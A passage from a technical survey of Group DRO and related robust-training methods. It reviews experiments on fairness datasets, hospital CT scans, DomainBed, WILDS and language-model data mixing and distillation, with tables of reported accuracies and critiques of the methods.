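| Income, by sex, 1 input | 62.8% | 56.5% | 58.1% |
| Income, by race, 1 input | 60.0% | 53.7% | 53.7% |
| Income, by sex, all inputs | 81.2% | 81.1% | 81.1% |

MixMax gained 1.6 to 3.2 points over equal weights in the first three rows. In the other nine tests, the difference was at most 0.4 points in either direction. The separate models require each person's group as an input, but they show the loss in accuracy when one model serves everyone. In the last row this loss is almost zero, so a better choice of weights can't help. Across the twelve tests, MixMax's gain had a correlation of 0.79 with this loss. The fourth row is an exception, perhaps because equal weights were already close to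 the least favourable ones.

The formula for combining the groups' own predictors avoids training a new model, but in ten of these twelve tests it gave lower worst-group accuracy than retraining on the same mixture. For income by sex with all inputs, it reached 76.6%, compared with 81.1% for retraining. Errors in the estimated input densities may explain the gap.

### Later tests on known groups

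*eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)* (Medina, Miñoza and Ibañez, 2026) reports a worst-group accuracy of 86.0% for Group DRO on a modified version of Waterbirds, compared with 23.7% for ERM. Five other methods scored between 84.4% and 85.6% without minimising the worst group's loss, including invariant risk minimisation and several methods that make features from different domains similar. All five, like Group DRO, sampled groups or domains equally often, whereas ERM sampled the data in their original proportions, so equal sampling may explain much of the improvement. ERM's result also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 21 points.

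Most of these experiments benefit from validation data with group labels and enough examples from the rare groups. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) tested a harder setting, with little data and a very strong shortcut that was also present in the validation data. Each method that needs group labels was run once with the true labels and once with labels from an automated tool, which clusters images by which parts of them influenced the classifier's decision. The tool performed poorly when the rare groups were very small.

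Methods that use explanations of the classifier's decisions generally did better than Group DRO. The most consistent was counterfactual knowledge distillation, which changes an image just enough to flip the classifier's decision and adds such images to the training data. Bender was also an author of the paper that introduced this method. The study applied Group DRO to a classifier that had already learned the shortcut. People normally use Group DRO from the start of training, so the comparison may understate how well it performs.

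Delzer and Bender also found that choosing settings was unreliable with so few validation examples from the rare groups. For example, suppose that 20 settings all have a true accuracy of 80% on a rare group, and that the validation data contain ten examples from it. If the errors are independent, there is about a 90% chance that at least one setting will score 100% by luck, despite being no better than the others. A hospital with very few deaths or readmissions would face the same problem.

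### Scans from four hospitals

Johnny, Guda and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification*, used real hospitals as the groups. They trained a network to detect COVID-19 in chest scans from four centres, with 1,222 scans for training and 308 for validation. They scored the network on each centre by averaging two F1 scores, one for patients with COVID-19 and one for those without. An F1 score is high when a model finds most of the cases in a class and raises few false alarms.

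| Loss | Average over centres | Lowest centre | Second-lowest centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss with class weights | 0.804 | 0.489 | 0.841 |
| Focal loss | 0.827 | 0.489 | 0.920 |
| Plain Group DRO | 0.817 | 0.483 | 0.909 |
| Group DRO with a penalty on unequal weights | 0.835 | 0.489 | 0.920 |

Focal loss, which gives more weight to scans that the model predicts badly, regardless of their source, did slightly better than plain Group DRO. The lowest-scoring centre had no COVID-19 cases in the validation data, so half of its score was always zero and its maximum was 0.5. The last column is therefore more informative, and there the best version of Group DRO only ties with focal loss.

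The penalty is meant to prevent one hard centre from getting all the weight. However, in the algorithm as the paper states it, the penalty does not appear in the rule that updates the weights and does not depend on the network's parameters. So it is unclear how the penalty could have improved training, and the differences between settings may be mostly noise.

The results of a second task suggest the same. Its groups combined sex with diagnosis, and only five training scans came from women with squamous cell carcinoma. As the strength of the penalty rose from 0 to 1 in four steps, the F1 score for this group went from 0.53 to 0.33, 0.38, 0.64 and 0.32. We would expect changes this erratic with only a handful of validation scans. The experiment also didn't hold out a hospital, so it can't show how the model would do at a fifth centre.

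### Hidden domains

The best-known test on hidden domains is DomainBed, a set of seven image datasets that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) introduced in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*. In PACS, for example, the domains are photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. Models train on all but one domain and are tested on the hidden one, and this is repeated for every domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz gave nine methods the same networks and the same number of tuning attempts, and trained 45,900 networks in total.

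Someone without target data must choose settings by accuracy on held-out source records. The table also gives results for settings chosen using target labels, which are unavailable in the situation Group DRO is meant for.

| Dataset | ERM, source validation | Group DRO, source validation | ERM, target validation | Group DRO, target validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 52.0% | 52.0% | 58.5% | 61.2% |
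| Rotated MNIST | 98.0% | 98.1% | 98.1% | 98.1% |
| VLCS | 77.4% | 77.2% | 77.8% | 77.4% |
| PACS | 85.7% | 84.1% | 87.1% | 87.2% |
| Office-Home | 67.5% | 66.9% | 67.1% | 67.7% |
| Terra Incognita | 47.2% | 47.0% | 52.7% | 53.1% |
| DomainNet | 41.2% | 33.7% | 41.6% | 34.0% |
| Average | 67.0% | 65.5% | 68.9% | 68.4% |

With source validation, Group DRO was 1.5 points behind ERM on average. DomainNet accounted for three quarters of that gap, and on the other six datasets the average gap was 0.4 points. With target validation, Group DRO was 0.6 points ahead on those six, mostly because of Colored MNIST. No other method beat ERM's average by more than a point under any way of choosing settings.

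Near-ties are roughly what the theory would predict. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that, outside Colored MNIST, the domains differ in their images but probably not in how an image relates to its label. As shown earlier, ERM and Group DRO share a solution when only the inputs differ and the model is flexible enough. The guarantee also doesn't cover these targets, because a sketch is not a mixture of photographs, paintings and cartoons.

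The DomainNet result is harder to explain. DomainNet is the largest of the seven datasets, so networks are least likely to fit it perfectly and the weights have more influence on the result. One of its six domains consists of very rough drawings that are hard to recognise, and Group DRO might give this domain most of the weight when it is a source. But that can't fully explain the result, because *Connecting Domains and Contrasting Samples* (2025) reports lower accuracy for Group DRO than for ERM on all six hidden domains, including the rough drawings, which were absent from training when they were the hidden domain.

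Average accuracy is perhaps the wrong measure for a method that targets the worst case, so the next table gives only each method's accuracy on the hidden domain where it did worst. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* reprints the PACS and VLCS figures from earlier work, and the DomainNet figures come from *Connecting Domains and Contrasting Samples*.

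| Dataset | Hardest hidden domain | ERM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | Sketches | 79.3% | 78.3% |
| VLCS | LabelMe photographs | 64.3% | 63.4% |
| DomainNet | Rough drawings | 13.9% | 9.3% |

Group DRO does worse here too. The differences on PACS and VLCS are small, but there is no sign of the worst-case protection people might hope for.

Recent papers mostly repeat this conclusion. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), a benchmark for models that combine several kinds of input, still cites DomainBed's finding that well-tuned ERM matches or beats the prominent methods. Many papers copy old scores for Group DRO into new tables, so there are fewer independent tests than tables.

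Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization*, trained 540 networks with five methods, including ERM and Group DRO, and asked which saved version of each network to use. Their rule keeps the versions whose source accuracy is within half a point of the best, then picks the one with the most reliable probabilities on source data. For Group DRO, the rule lowered log loss on the hidden domains of all three datasets, but it changed average accuracy by less than 0.3 points and hardly affected the worst hidden domain.

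They also prove that no rule based only on source data can always pick the most accurate version. Suppose two versions disagree about one image, and the target contains only copies of that image. If the label is the one the first version gives, the first version is always right and the second is always wrong. If the label is the second version's, the result reverses, and there is no way to tell from the source data which target will come up. Any rule for choosing settings therefore needs an assumption about how the target relates to the sources, as Group DRO does.

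### Cameras, molecules and cell images

The WILDS benchmarks use domains that arise in practice, such as wildlife cameras in different places. The earlier result, in which Group DRO had a higher risk than ERM at both the median and the worst camera, comes from one of these datasets. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis that covers the same quantile method, adds a second dataset on predicting molecular properties. On both datasets, Group DRO tended to have a heavier tail than ERM, meaning that very high risks were more common across the test domains.

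Performance also depends on how the data is divided into domains. *Who Needs Labels?* (2026) applied Group DRO to images of cells. With a large step size for the weights, Group DRO scored 52.5% when the groups were cell lines, but 42.3% when they were the plates the cells were prepared on. Dividing the data into many small groups leaves too little in each to estimate its loss well, and a plate may have little to do with what makes a new image difficult.

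Some systems that include Group DRO do well on unfamiliar domains. In *RoME*, Pu, Geng and colleagues (2025) trained a network to suggest solutions to integer programming problems, which involve choosing whole numbers to minimise a quantity under constraints. Training on three families of problems improved results on five families by an average of 67.7% over strong baselines. But the system also sends each problem to specialised subnetworks and trains them to tolerate small changes in the problem's description, so the improvement can't be attributed to Group DRO alone.

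### Choosing data for language models

Developers of language models can also use Group DRO's domain weights to decide how much training text to take from sources such as web pages, books and code. DoReMi (Xie et al., 2023) first trains a small reference model. It then trains a second small model with Group DRO, using the amount by which this model's loss exceeds the reference model's. It discards the second model and uses the domain weights, averaged over training, as the data mixture for a much larger model.

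Thudi and Maddison point out that it is unclear whether better mixtures of this kind help because the model learns faster or because the final model is better. They tested the weights directly on an artificial problem with three sources, each generating short sequences of four symbols at random according to its own rules. Knowing the rules let them calculate the worst-source loss of the best possible predictor for each mixture. MixMax's weights gave a lower loss than DoReMi's, and the weights from ordinary Group DRO were about as good as equal weights. MixMax's advantage grew as the sources became less alike. However, the models were tiny, and each method's settings were chosen using its results on test data.

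*GRAPE* (Fan, Glarou and Jaggi, 2025) weights target tasks separately from sources of training text. Group DRO sets the weights on the target tasks, giving more to those that have improved least. The method then chooses the mixture of training text that most reduces the loss on the heavily weighted tasks. On two large text collections, it beat the alternatives on six reasoning benchmarks. In another test, it chose a mixture of widely used languages that improved models of eight languages with little text of their own. Developers need examples of the target tasks, so the method does not apply when the target is unseen. It does avoid training mostly on a source just because that source is hard to predict.

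Researchers have also applied the idea to later stages of training. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) groups problems by difficulty when it trains a model to solve them by trial and error. The difficulty levels depend on the model's current performance, so the groups change during training and there is no fixed set of mixtures for a guarantee to cover.

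Other work defines the groups as people with different preferences between pairs of answers. *TPO* (2026) objects that Group DRO then keeps the distribution within each group fixed and doesn't model changes in what people ask or which answers they prefer to the same question. Changing the mix of groups does change both, but only in the linked way described earlier, and it can't represent a change in preferences within a group.

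### When noise takes over the weights

*Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* gives the most detailed account of how Group DRO fails in language-model training. A small model learned mathematics, code and instruction following from three expert models, and Group DRO with raw losses gave the whole budget to code. Dividing each loss by its value early in training removed the difference in scale but left two other problems.

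Both come from the way the weights accumulate. Let $m_d^{(s)}$ be the measured loss for subject $d$ at step $s$, and $I_d$ its early value. If the weights start equal, the usual update gives

$$\log\frac{q_d}{q_k}=\eta\sum_{s}\left(\frac{m_d^{(s)}}{I_d}-\frac{m_k^{(s)}}{I_k}\right),$$

so every past measurement counts as much as the latest one. The measurements come from a few answers per subject and are noisy. In one run the apparent worst subject changed 52 times in 145 steps, and in more than half of the ordinary steps its lead was smaller than the typical noise. The sum of such errors tends to drift further from zero as training goes on.

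A brief spike in loss can do lasting damage for the same reason. In that run, the loss on code rose to about 30 times its usual level within a dozen steps. This raised the weight on code from 0.30 to 0.56, and the weight stayed high until the end, even though code was no longer the worst subject. To reverse the increase, the other subjects' losses would have had to exceed those on code by an equally large total.

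The remedy in the paper has three parts:

1. Shift the budget only slightly when the differences between subjects are within the noise.
2. Limit each measurement to a fixed multiple of the recent median, and calculate the basic allocation afresh each time instead of building on the old weights.
3. Define the worst subject as the one that has slipped furthest from its own best level, and give it a limited amount of extra budget.

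The table compares this method with a fixed mixture and with plain Group DRO on six benchmarks, averaged over three runs.

| Benchmark | Fixed mixture | Plain Group DRO | Modified method |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 23.3% | 23.9% | 26.7% |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 23.3% | 24.7% | 26.1% |
| LiveCodeBench v5 (code) | 21.4% | 23.4% | 23.8% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (code) | 21.3% | 22.1% | 23.0% |
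| IFEval (instructions) | 72.4% | 74.0% | 74.7% |
| IFBench (instructions) | 21.0% | 23.4% | 23.1% |

Plain Group DRO beat the fixed mixture on all six benchmarks despite its unstable weights, but on four of them it did worse than two methods that favour subjects on which the model is improving quickly. The modified method came first on five. On the sixth, IFBench, it did slightly worse than plain Group DRO. IFBench is the closest of the six to a hidden domain, because its 58 kinds of instruction never occur in the training data.

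The worst-case part of the modified method seems to have mattered least. Switching off the extra budget for the subject that had declined most lowered five scores by between 0.1 and 0.5 points and raised IFEval by 1.0, so the average over the six benchmarks hardly changed. Removing the allowance for noise lowered that average by 0.6 points, and removing the limit on spikes lowered it by 0.3. Each of these tests was a single run, so the exact figures are uncertain, but most of the improvement over plain Group DRO appears to come from handling noisy measurements better and from rewarding progress.
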